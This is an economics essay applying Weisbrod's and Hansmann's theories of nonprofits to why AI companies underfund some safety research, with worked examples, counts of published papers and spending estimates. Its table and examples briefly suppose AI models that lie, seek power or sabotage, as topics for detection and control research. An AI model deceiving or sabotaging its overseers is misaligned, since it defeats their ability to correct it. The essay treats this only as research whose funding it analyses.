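# Weisbrod's theory of nonprofits and the underprovision of AI safety: which goods private companies leave out, and whether donations or public money would supply them

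## Weisbrod's theory of nonprofits and the theory of donor trust

Weisbrod's theory of nonprofits is an economic explanation of why organisations that are neither businesses nor governments supply goods that benefit the public. In economics, a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control the organisation. When the American economist Burton Weisbrod wrote *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), economists had a theory of firms and a newer theory of government, but no comparable theory of organisations such as the Red Cross. His explanation, published in 1975, was that government supplies a shared good in roughly the amount a political majority wants, and some of the people who want more pay for it through voluntary organisations.

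A companion theory, from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, concerns why people who want to pay for more of a shared good would give their money to a nonprofit when an ordinary business could offer to do the same work. Hansmann argues that donors often cannot check what their money bought, so they have more trust in an organisation whose managers cannot keep any unspent money for themselves.

Both theories came from the study of hospitals, charities and schools, but much of the work on AI safety has the same economic features. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety research aims to make these models behave as intended and to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its developer's safeguards work. The companies do a good deal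 of both. But a published method for detecting when a model lies helps every developer, including competitors who paid nothing for it, and a lower chance of an AI disaster helps people who have never bought an AI company's products. No company can charge for all of that benefit, so each has reason to do less of the work than the public would want.

### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. A sandwich is a private good because whoever eats it uses it up, and the shop can refuse to hand it over. The light from a lighthouse is a public good because one ship's use leaves no less for others, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who never contributed. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, gives scientific research, public monuments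 and noncommercial broadcasting as typical public goods. Club goods are not used up either, but the supplier can exclude outsiders. A subscription television channel is a club good because another viewer costs the company almost nothing, and it can cut off anyone who stops paying.

Public goods are prone to free riding, which means benefiting from a good that others pay for without contributing. Suppose a lighthouse costs 100 and is worth 20 to each of ten shipowners. It is worth building, because its total value to them is 200. But an owner who built it alone would lose 80, and each owner does best if the other nine pay. If all ten reason this way, nobody builds the lighthouse.

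Suppliers can often choose whether to keep people from using a good. Weisbrod's example is employment agencies, which all gather information about vacancies and workers. A public agency lets the information circulate, while a private one keeps it confidential so that it can sell it. Weisbrod calls what the private agency sells a private-good substitute, a good that buyers get for their own use in place of a public good. By the definitions above it is closer to a club good, since ten job-seekers can read the same list. He judges the secrecy rational for the agency but wasteful for society, because the list costs the same to compile and fewer people get to use it.

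He also warns against calling a good public without asking who values it. In a footnote he suggests speaking of Catholics' public goods, or water-sports enthusiasts' public goods, because what matters is how many people value the good at the same time. Everyone gets the same army, so a larger one is a public good for citizens who want it and a public bad for pacifists.

### How government leaves some people wanting more

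Weisbrod assumes that citizens differ in how much they value a shared good. Government pays for the good out of taxes, and no workable tax charges each citizen exactly what one more unit is worth to them. Officials do not know those values, and citizens would understate them if their taxes depended on what they reported. People who want more of the good could in principle pay people who want less to vote for it, but strategic bargaining, information costs and laws against selling votes hinder such deals.

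Someone then has to choose one quantity for everybody. Under majority voting, the quantity chosen is the one preferred by the median voter, for whom as many people want less as want more. Weisbrod's argument does not require majority rule. A political process that gave extra weight to the loudest complainers would settle on a different quantity, but the argument would still hold as long as many voters ended up dissatisfied.

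Citizens who get more of the good than they want can do little except move away or lobby. Citizens who want more can also set up a smaller unit of government, which is one reason cities, counties and states all run parks. They can also buy a substitute for their own use or form a voluntary organisation. Weisbrod expects all of these to happen at the same time, not in sequence.

Private substitutes can draw spending away from public goods. A shipowner who thinks the coast has too few lighthouses can install radar. A household that wants cleaner air can buy a filter, and one that wants more policing can buy locks, an alarm or a dog. Weisbrod says buyers like these substitutes because they control them. Radar travels with its owner's ship, while a lighthouse stays in one place and runs on one timetable for every ship. But radar doesn't help other ships, and a buyer who bears the full cost will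 choose the version with the most private benefit and give little weight to its effects on others. A thriving market in burglar alarms may therefore be a sign of too little policing, and a better-functioning system might have spent the alarm money on police. Weisbrod expects people to rely more on substitutes as their incomes rise. At low incomes they buy neither version, then they come to want the public good, and at high enough incomes they increasingly buy the private one, such as cars in place of buses and paperbacks in place of libraries.

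The remaining option is voluntary organisations, which, in Weisbrod's account, differ from the others by supplying more of the shared good itself. They are also hard to finance, since nobody has to donate. Weisbrod thinks they survive partly because social pressure from neighbours and colleagues makes donating less voluntary than it looks, though refusing carries no legal penalty. Some people enjoy giving or being thanked. Others get something tangible in return, and his examples are a road atlas for a $3 donation and a donor's name on a hospital wing. He considers voluntary provision second best, but worth having because every alternative open to these citizens is also inefficient.

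Weisbrod's theory predicts that nonprofits will supply a new shared good before government does, because demand for it does not arise in everyone at once. While only a minority want the good, the median voter wants none and government supplies none. Weisbrod finds this pattern in sixteenth-century England, where government provided very few civilian services and private philanthropy paid for schools, hospitals, toll-free roads, fire-fighting equipment, bridges, drainage canals, docks, libraries and the care of prisoners. He calls this a fragment of evidence, and it is no more than that, because Tudor England had no real median voter and a crown with little administrative reach could have produced the same pattern whatever its subjects wanted.

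Weisbrod's comparison of American hospitals is better evidence that nonprofits supply shared goods. Among hospitals with fewer than 50 beds in 1969, 80.3% of public hospitals and 78.5% of nonprofits had an emergency department, compared with 58.7% of for-profits. Weisbrod had classified 21 hospital services as collective and nine as private beforehand. Public and nonprofit hospitals predominated in all 21 collective services, and for-profit hospitals in all nine private ones. However, nonprofit and public hospitals were less alike than he had predicted. Across the range of services, they differed from each other by more than chance would explain, though by less than either differed from the for-profits.

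### Seven taxpayers and two donors

Weisbrod illustrated his argument with a diagram of seven taxpayers who pay equal taxes. In a numerical version, each unit of the good costs 70, so each taxpayer pays 10 per unit. When the current quantity is *q*, a taxpayer's benefit from one more unit is *a* − *q*, or zero if that is negative. The number *a* is higher for taxpayers who want the good more, and its seven values are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 170 and 170.

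Each taxpayer wants the quantity to rise to *a* − 10, where one more unit is worth the 10 it adds to the tax bill.

| Taxpayer | *a* | Quantity wanted at a tax of 10 | Value of one more unit at 40 | At 100 | At 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Six | 170 | 160 | 130 | 70 | 35 |
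| Seven | 170 | 160 | 130 | 70 | 35 |
| All seven | | | 290 | 140 | 70 |

Taxpayer four is the median voter, so the government supplies 40 units. Taxpayers one to four would vote down any proposal for more, and taxpayers four to seven would vote down any proposal for less. Taxpayer one pays 400 in tax for units they value at 200, while taxpayers six and seven would each gain 130 from another unit.

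The efficient quantity is the one at which the last unit's value to everyone combined equals its cost. Above 60 units only people six and seven benefit, so the condition is 2 × (170 − *q*) = 70, which gives 135. Six and seven would vote for more, 160, because the other five would pay most of the bill. The shortfall is therefore smaller than the people who most want the good would suggest when others are paying for it.

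If people can also donate, a donor who pays for an extra unit pays the whole 70, because the other six no longer have to share the cost. Taxpayer five values the next unit at 20 and gives nothing. Taxpayers six and seven each value it at 130, so donations begin. Each additional unit is worth a little less to them than the one before, and at 100 units it is worth 170 − 100 = 70 to each of them, which is exactly what it costs. Beyond that, a unit is worth less than 70 to either of them, so neither gives any more.

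They stop even though unit 101 is worth nearly 140 to the two of them together, because each counts only their own half of that value. Free riding also takes another form, because either donor would pay for all 60 extra units if the other paid for none, so each has a reason to hold back and see what the other does. The total is 100 however they split it. It would also be 100 if government raised its own supply to 60, because the donors would cut their gifts by the same 20 units, which economists call crowding out.

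In this example, moving from 40 units to 135 would bring the seven taxpayers a net gain of 9,275, and donations achieve 8,050 of that. But this depends on two people who finance most of the missing units because each cares enough to pay the full price of a unit alone. If the last three values of *a* were 100 each, the median voter would still choose 40. One more unit would then be worth 60 to each of the three keen taxpayers and 190 to the whole group, but nobody would donate, because a unit costs 70. Wide but moderate support for a public good can therefore produce no donations. Donors also decide what kind of good they finance, which is part of what the political scientist Lester Salamon meant by voluntary failure, the built-in weaknesses of charity.

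Weisbrod notes that if only a few people value a good highly, they might strike a bargain and reach nearly the right amount. For example, six and seven could agree to pay 35 each for every unit after the hundredth, and both would then be willing to go on to 135 units. Two million people could not hold each other to such a deal as two people can.

Weisbrod's other remedy is a public subsidy for voluntary giving. If government paid half the cost of each donated unit, a donor in the original example would face a price of 35 and give until one more unit was worth 35, at 135 units. This ignores the donor's share of the tax that funds the subsidy. Real subsidies include tax deductions for gifts and direct grants, such as the American government's funding for hospital construction. Weisbrod argues that the size of the subsidy should depend on the severity of the free-rider problem, and he doubts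 that making gifts either fully deductible or not deductible at all could be ideal.

He also thinks that a majority would vote for such a subsidy, since the median voter gets some benefit from additional units and would pay only part of their cost. This isn't always true. In the example, taxpayer four gets nothing from any unit beyond 50, and the donors reach 100 without help. A subsidy to carry them from 100 to 135 would be efficient, but five of the seven taxpayers would vote against it. Weisbrod's argument does work in the version with three moderately keen taxpayers and no donations. There, a subsidy of 20 per unit would bring in donors up to a total of 50 units, and would cost taxpayer four about 29 for benefits worth 50. So public support for subsidising a nonprofit depends on whether the typical voter still wants more of what it makes.

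### Why donors would trust a nonprofit

Nothing so far requires the supplier to be a nonprofit, since taxpayers six and seven could hire a company to produce their 60 extra units. Hansmann's theory addresses why the supplier might be a nonprofit. It has two distinct parts: a problem, which he calls contract failure, and a legal rule that eases it.

Contract failure occurs when payers cannot check what they are getting, so an ordinary contract does not protect them. Hansmann treats donors as buyers, so someone who gives to the Red Cross is buying disaster relief. He imagines a profit-seeking rival to the aid charity CARE that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The customer never meets the children and cannot easily learn whether the milk arrived. The firm's owners could send less, or none, and keep the difference.

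He finds the same problem in nursing homes and day care, where the person receiving the service is often a poor judge of it, and in public goods. Someone who pays for a public good can see the product and still not know what the payment did. Suppose taxpayer six sends 70 to a company that promises one more unit, while government supplies 40 units and taxpayer seven pays for an unknown number. Taxpayer six can see the total but can't tell whether it would have been one unit lower without the payment. A listener who donates to a radio station and a donor to heart research are in the same position.

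The nondistribution constraint is the legal rule that a nonprofit may not pay out its surplus to the people who control it. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, as long as it puts the surplus towards its purposes, and it may pay its managers reasonable salaries. It cannot issue shares that carry both control and a claim on the profits. The managers of the milk charity therefore gain much less by skimping on milk than the owners of the milk company would, so a donor who can inspect neither has a reason to prefer the charity.

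The economist Maitreesh Ghatak, who wrote a chapter for Powell and Bromley's 2020 handbook, *The Nonprofit Sector*, expresses the logic in a few symbols. A supplier can provide high quality at cost *c*<sub>h</sub> or low quality at the lower cost *c*<sub>l</sub>. Buyers cannot tell which they are getting, so both sell at the same price *p*. The owner of a firm earns *p* − *c*<sub>h</sub> from high quality and *p* − *c*<sub>l</sub> from low quality, and so chooses low. The manager of a nonprofit cannot take home the saving of *c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>l</sub> and so has no financial reason to cut quality, though high salaries and perks can allow the manager to capture some of the saving. The same rule also weakens the manager's incentive to cut wasteful costs.

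Weisbrod explains why there is demand for a nonprofit's output, and Hansmann explains why donors would trust a nonprofit to meet it. Even if six and seven trusted a nonprofit completely, donations would stop at 100, because the nondistribution constraint does not reduce free riding. Supply would stay at 40 if they trusted nobody, however much more they wanted. Hansmann's argument also covers organisations that Weisbrod's does not. He separates donative nonprofits, which are funded by gifts, from commercial nonprofits, which are funded by the prices they charge. A nursing home that sells beds to individual patients may supply no public good at all, but its customers can still have good reason to care who keeps the surplus.

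### What Weisbrod took from the trust argument

Weisbrod came to use both theories. Weisbrod and Schlesinger (1981), in *Proprietary, Nonprofit, and Governmental Organization Behavior in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, adopted Hansmann's nondistribution constraint by name and applied it to nursing homes in Wisconsin. They asked whether different kinds of owner deliver what they promise, and whether customers treat the kind of owner as a sign of quality. They used violations of state regulations, adjusted for differences between homes, as a proxy for the gap between promise and delivery, and formal complaints as a proxy for customers' expectations. Customers behaved as if nonprofit homes were more trustworthy, but the record of violations suggested that for-profit homes were.

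By his 1988 book, *The Nonprofit Economy*, Weisbrod had made the trust argument central. Holmen (2012), in *The Nonprofit Theory Revisited*, quotes his statement there that nonprofits are "largely a way of solving informational problems". Weisbrod also kept the unmet-demand argument. In the summary published by the Institute for Research on Poverty as *The role of the nonprofit sector*, he sorts nonprofits into three types. Private nonprofits, such as country clubs and trade associations, serve their own members. Collective nonprofits supply shared goods, such as medical research, for citizens who want more than the majority will vote for. Trust nonprofits compete with businesses in services whose quality is hard to judge, such as nursing homes and blood banks.

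The book's evidence on nursing homes was more favorable to nonprofits. They gave their patients fewer sedatives than for-profit homes did, and over the long term families were more likely to be satisfied with the care. This may not contradict the 1981 result. Weisbrod and Schlesinger had observed that regulations tend to cover what inspectors can easily monitor and to miss "tender, loving care". Perhaps for-profit homes did better on what inspectors checked and nonprofits on what they could not check. Two sets of results from one industry cannot settle that, but they do show that evidence of customers' trust in a nonprofit is not evidence of its performance.

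Weisbrod also concluded that if society gives a service to nonprofits or government because its quality is hard to measure, managing that service by simple performance measures is likely to go wrong. The public policy scholar Steven Kelman singled this out as a good point in *When You Can't Trust the Market*, his 1988 review of the book. For example, it is easy to inspect a school's test scores but not how well it forms character. Grading a safety evaluator by the number of reports it publishes would run into the same difficulty.

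### Do more varied populations have larger nonprofit sectors?

If nonprofits serve people who want more of a public good than the median voter will support, there should be little nonprofit activity where everyone wants much the same and more where tastes vary widely. Weisbrod illustrated the idea with religion. Governments supported churches heavily in Spain and Ireland, where nearly everyone shared one faith, and far less in the United States, where no single church could win a majority for public money.

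Weisbrod's first test used American data from 1929 to 1969. He predicted that government's share of the economy, excluding defence, would be smaller when the population was more varied in income, age, education, religion, race and urban living. Five of the six measures pointed in the predicted direction, but only religion and race were statistically significant. With 24 observations and 13 explanatory variables, the test could not have shown much either way. It also measured the size of government, not the nonprofit sector.

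Later researchers tested the prediction about nonprofits directly and reached different conclusions. Lu (2017), in *Does Population Heterogeneity Really Matter to Nonprofit Sector Size?*, pooled 491 estimates from 37 studies. More varied places had larger nonprofit sectors on average, but the correlation was tiny, between 0.020 and 0.147. Squaring the higher figure shows that variety could account for about 2% of the differences between places. Variety in age, education, ethnicity, language and religion fitted the prediction better than variety in income or employment.

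The link may be so weak partly because variety can both encourage and discourage nonprofits. Weisbrod's account is nearly all about demand, but as Lu stresses, an organisation also needs someone to found it and someone to fund it. Several studies Lu reviews found that people in more diverse communities trust each other less, join fewer groups and give less to local causes. Variety may therefore increase the number of people who want something government doesn't provide, while making them less willing to pay for it together.

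Paarlberg and Zuhlke (2019), in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested a more exact version of the theory, in which variety should lead to lower government funding, and lower government funding should go with a larger nonprofit sector. Their results did not support it, because although more varied places had larger nonprofit sectors, the link was through larger government, not smaller. That fits a rival view in which government and nonprofits depend on each other, for instance because public agencies pay nonprofits to deliver services.

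These results weaken the case for using the theory to forecast how large a nonprofit sector will be. They do less to undermine its explanation of how one particular good comes to be in short supply, because almost none of this research measures what people want. It uses the make-up of a population as a proxy for the variety of its demands, and then counts nonprofits of every kind, from food banks to opera companies. For a single good such as AI evaluation, one can look directly at what government supplies, who wants more, and whether those people pay. Two warnings from the research still apply there. Unmet demand does not guarantee that a supplier will appear, and a nonprofit does not necessarily shrink when government grows, since public money may fund it.

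### Five questions to ask of any safety work

Together, the two theories suggest what to find out about a piece of safety research, a shared tool or an evaluator before deciding that it needs more money.

1. Who benefits? A fix that stops one company's chatbot from insulting customers mostly benefits that company, which has every reason to pay for it. A way of detecting sabotage by any model benefits nearly everyone, and most of them will never be anybody's customer.
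2. Who can be excluded? The same finding is a public good if its authors publish it, a club good if a few companies share it among themselves, and of use to only one company if it stays in-house.
3. Who pays? Donors, taxpayers and AI companies want different things for their money and differ in how well they can check what they got. If the payer cannot check, it matters who keeps the surplus.
4. What is missing? The measure is the work whose value to everyone exceeds its cost, which may be well short of what its keenest supporters would like others to fund.
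5. Would money supply it? A grant adds nothing if it pays for work that would have happened anyway; economists call the part that would not have happened the grant's additionality. The seven-taxpayer example also takes for granted that 70 always buys another unit. An evaluator that needs to test an unreleased model, and whose developer will not let it in, cannot buy that unit with a larger donation.

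## Safety research that AI companies publish, keep secret or leave undone

An AI company chooses safety research by its value to the company, which can be far less than its value to everyone. Suppose a company could build a detector for sabotage by AI models. The project would cost $10 million and be worth $6 million to the company, through accidents avoided and customers reassured. If the company published the method, each of its three rivals would also gain $6 million. The four companies together would get $24 million of value for $10 million, before counting benefits to anyone outside the industry. But the company that built the detector would lose $4 million, so it would not build it. The rivals' $18 million gain is a spillover, a benefit of a firm's research to others who did not pay for it. A grant of just over $4 million would change the company's decision.

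Suppose the same company could also spend $10 million on reducing its model's factual errors, and that this would be worth $12 million to it. The company would do this work without a grant, so a foundation that paid for it would raise the company's profits without adding to the supply of safety research.

The company may still keep the results secret. If publishing them would cost it $1 million in lost business, it will do the research but not publish, even if each rival would gain $6 million from reading the results. A grant for the research would still change nothing, because the company would do the work anyway, but a payment of just over $1 million for publication would give each rival that $6 million gain.

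Funders cannot tell whether a project is worth $6 million or $12 million to a company, and a company that wants a grant has a reason to give the lower figure. So funders have to judge by the kind of work and by what companies do without a grant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique that became profitable. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, but it also made models much more useful. Without it, a language model predicts the next words of a text, and may continue a question when the user wanted an answer. The technique made chatbots a profitable product, and the profits led to more work on making models powerful. *On closed-door AI safety research*,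 an essay about unpublished work, describes the technique's overall effect on safety as disputed. Once chatbots were on sale, no developer needed a grant to use human feedback. A grant in 2017, when the technique was new and there was no chatbot market, might well have paid for research that would not otherwise have happened.

### What company researchers publish

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category and asked whether work in each category would help a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its models more useful.

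| Category | Papers | What the work might do for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens high-stakes markets |
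| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, and may make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable, though much of the work is theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's way of building AI) | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little, and may bring bad publicity or legal liability |
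| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Helps AI agents work together, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model could do) | 0 | Little, except to let a company deploy models it does not fully trust |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected that companies would continue to have little reason to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They concluded that those areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists and universities.

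The paper counts match companies' incentives less closely than they first appear to. Honest AI would be very valuable in a product, but only three papers were about it. Interpretability had 19, although few customers would notice progress on it. Anthropic produced most of those, perhaps because of its history and values. Multi-agent safety had none, partly because the search rules missed relevant work by Google DeepMind. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the counts are not an independent test of the judgments.

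A larger sample suggests more clearly that companies study what their customers care about. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The companies' safety and reliability research increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing before release.

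Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for eight areas of risk that arise once people are using a model, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies overall, with credit for joint papers divided between them. On invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, universities had 28 papers and companies had 24. On misinformation, which often harms people who are not the company's customers, universities had 53 and companies had 8.

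Some of the numbers fit this explanation less well. Companies wrote six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, against 16 from universities, which is close to the usual ratio. None of those papers covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so something else must explain why they neglected these topics. Strauss and colleagues point to a lack of data, because only the companies have the user logs and incident reports that such research needs. The companies also have a reason not to share these records, since a log that shows bias or manipulation could help someone sue them.

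Counts from 2026 show that AI safety research has grown and that organisations other than AI companies lead most of it. *Brainrot* (2026) reports over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, about 12% of all papers there, compared with about 600, or 9%, in 2022. Only ten of some 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examines about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of them, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, because company researchers often co-author or mentor work that others lead.

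The topics of safety papers have also shifted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that robustness, defences, capability control and the study of threats together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability fell from 56% to 33%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of concepts such as agency and optimisation, fell from 18% to under 1%, though shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. Delaney and colleagues had counted agent foundations as safety by design, one of the areas they expected companies to neglect. But agent foundations may not be underfunded, because work that almost nobody expects to succeed may be worth less than it costs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main proponents, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

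### What a count of papers cannot show

When a topic has no papers, perhaps nobody did the work, or a company did it and kept it secret. A research grant could help fill the gap, but it might only repeat what a company has already done.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept safety research secret or left it undone. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately.

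The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis looked at 317 AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion while private and found that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, as 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers or preprints. However, Ioannidis did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to release their research.

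*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 tally of company publications, opens with a warning that its count may have little to do with what readers want to know. Even an accurate count gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. Secrecy probably distorts the count more for some topics than for others. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back a good deal of robustness research, since a paper on resisting attacks can also help attackers.

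The most direct evidence of unpublished safety work comes from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company did publish most of its research relevant to extinction risk. Both can be right, because they were describing different kinds of safety work.

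### Reasons for secrecy and reasons to publish

A company that publishes a safety method gives away whatever advantage the method brought. Business customers may pay more for a safer and more reliable model, but a company can't sell itself as the only safe supplier if its rivals have the same methods. Patents do little to protect that advantage. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher whom 许 quotes, contrasts this with the drug industry, where a patent can protect a finding after publication. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and sought patents on parts of it, but another researcher observes that nobody pays Google to use the design.

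*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests further motives, some of them speculative. A company might save its best methods until regulation tightens and rivals are unprepared. It might hide a method that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it. It might also avoid describing a danger it cannot yet fix. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish work on a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to research that drew attention to extinction risk. Gao did not feel such pressure, but warned that other staff might.

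The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Two Anthropic researchers gave the essay's author a more favourable account of their company. One said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish all of it.

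The essay describes 2025 interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in the self-driving car industry said that companies were reluctant to share crash data because it gave them a competitive edge. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because a self-driving car company must show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety knowledge brings it to market sooner. AI developers have mostly not had to show that their products are safe before releasing them.

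Some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives companies both a selfish and a public-spirited reason for secrecy. Interpretability research, for example, might reveal when a model is lying and also suggest how to build a stronger one. Publishing it could help rivals improve their products, and it could also speed up a technology that the company considers dangerous. An outsider who knows only that the company didn't publish cannot tell which reason was decisive. Often it was probably neither. The essay attributes most unpublished safety work to causes such as the time it takes to write a good paper and results that seem too minor to publish.

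Companies publish as much as they do because publishing also benefits them. Impressive papers attract researchers, who can judge the quality of the work better than most customers, and can improve a company's standing with the public and regulators. A company that develops safety evaluations may also shape the tests that regulators later require, and Delaney and colleagues warn that it might prefer tests that are easy to pass.

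A company also has reason to help its rivals avoid a disaster, since a serious accident at one developer could bring public distrust and strict regulation on all of them. If publishing the error-reduction method costs the company $1 million in business but spares it $2 million in expected damage from rivals' accidents, it will publish without being paid to. This reason to publish is strongest for methods that prevent disasters and weakest for methods that mainly please customers. Companies may therefore be most willing to share research on preventing disasters, even though they have the least commercial reason to do it.

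### Safety knowledge and what it takes to produce it

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) distinguish safety knowledge from the resources that produce it. Published knowledge, such as a way to detect deception, is close to a global public good because developers in any country can use it. Computing power, research funding and skilled staff are not public goods, because each can go to only one project at a time and can be withheld.

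They also see drawbacks to calling AI safety a global public good. Doing so can spread responsibility so widely that the leading developers and governments escape it. If everyone expects companies to share whatever they discover, companies also have less reason to pay for the research.

Computing power is scarce enough that more money may not easily buy more safety research inside a company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially devotes 5% of its chips to safety research, 50% to work on more capable models and 45% to serving customers. If the extra chips for safety come from the customers' share, capabilities advance at the same speed but customers get less. If they come from capability work, progress slows, but less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, halving the share of chips for that work cuts its pace to about 71%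 of the original. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs people's exposure to the risks of existing models and postpones the benefits of better ones.

In Gan's main scenario, moving chips from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages follow from assumed levels of risk and are not forecasts. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic states that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded its capacity. An hour of computing for safety research may therefore cost the company an hour of sales, which can be worth more than the rent on the chips. A grant would have to make up for those sales or pay for computing power elsewhere.

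Skilled staff present a similar problem, because a grant that lets one safety team hire an experienced researcher from another will mostly move work between the teams. Access to an unreleased model is different. One more researcher can use the model and leave almost as much for everyone else, but its developer can refuse to give access.

### Knowing how to be safe and being safe

One successful research team can supply a safety method to the whole world, but the method protects people only where developers use it. AI Impacts (2016) applied Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, which sorts them by whose effort determines the supply. Asteroid defence is a single-best-effort good, because one country that deflects the asteroid saves everybody. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. AI Impacts treated the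 technical problems of AI safety, considered by themselves, as a single-best-effort good. Blomquist and colleagues point out that unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere, which makes safe development a weakest-link good.

Suppose three careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5.3%. A research programme that halves the risk at the three careful companies lowers the combined chance only to 5.1%. If the careless company adopts the same methods and also halves its risk, the total falls to about 2.6%.

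Care varies a great deal between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades are reviewers' judgments of how companies behave and do not measure the chance of a disaster. Companies can also fail to use the knowledge they have. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

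Developers readily adopted training on human feedback because it improved their products. They have much less reason to adopt a safeguard that slows a model down, uses a lot of computing power or turns customers away. Research funding can help by reducing these drawbacks, and if they become small enough, companies may adopt the safeguard on their own. Otherwise, regulation, legal liability or customer demand has to give careless companies a reason to use it.

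Slowing down together is even harder, because nobody can do it for the others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the problem to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to race whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too.

### How much would be worth spending?

Jones has also estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats human extinction as a single risk that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years, and asks how much income people would give up to reduce it. If they spend *x*, the remaining risk is

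*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αx*</sup>

Here *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *α* is how effective spending is. The baseline sets *δ*<sub>0</sub> at 1% and *φ* at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety regulation, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time changes this figure considerably.

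| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

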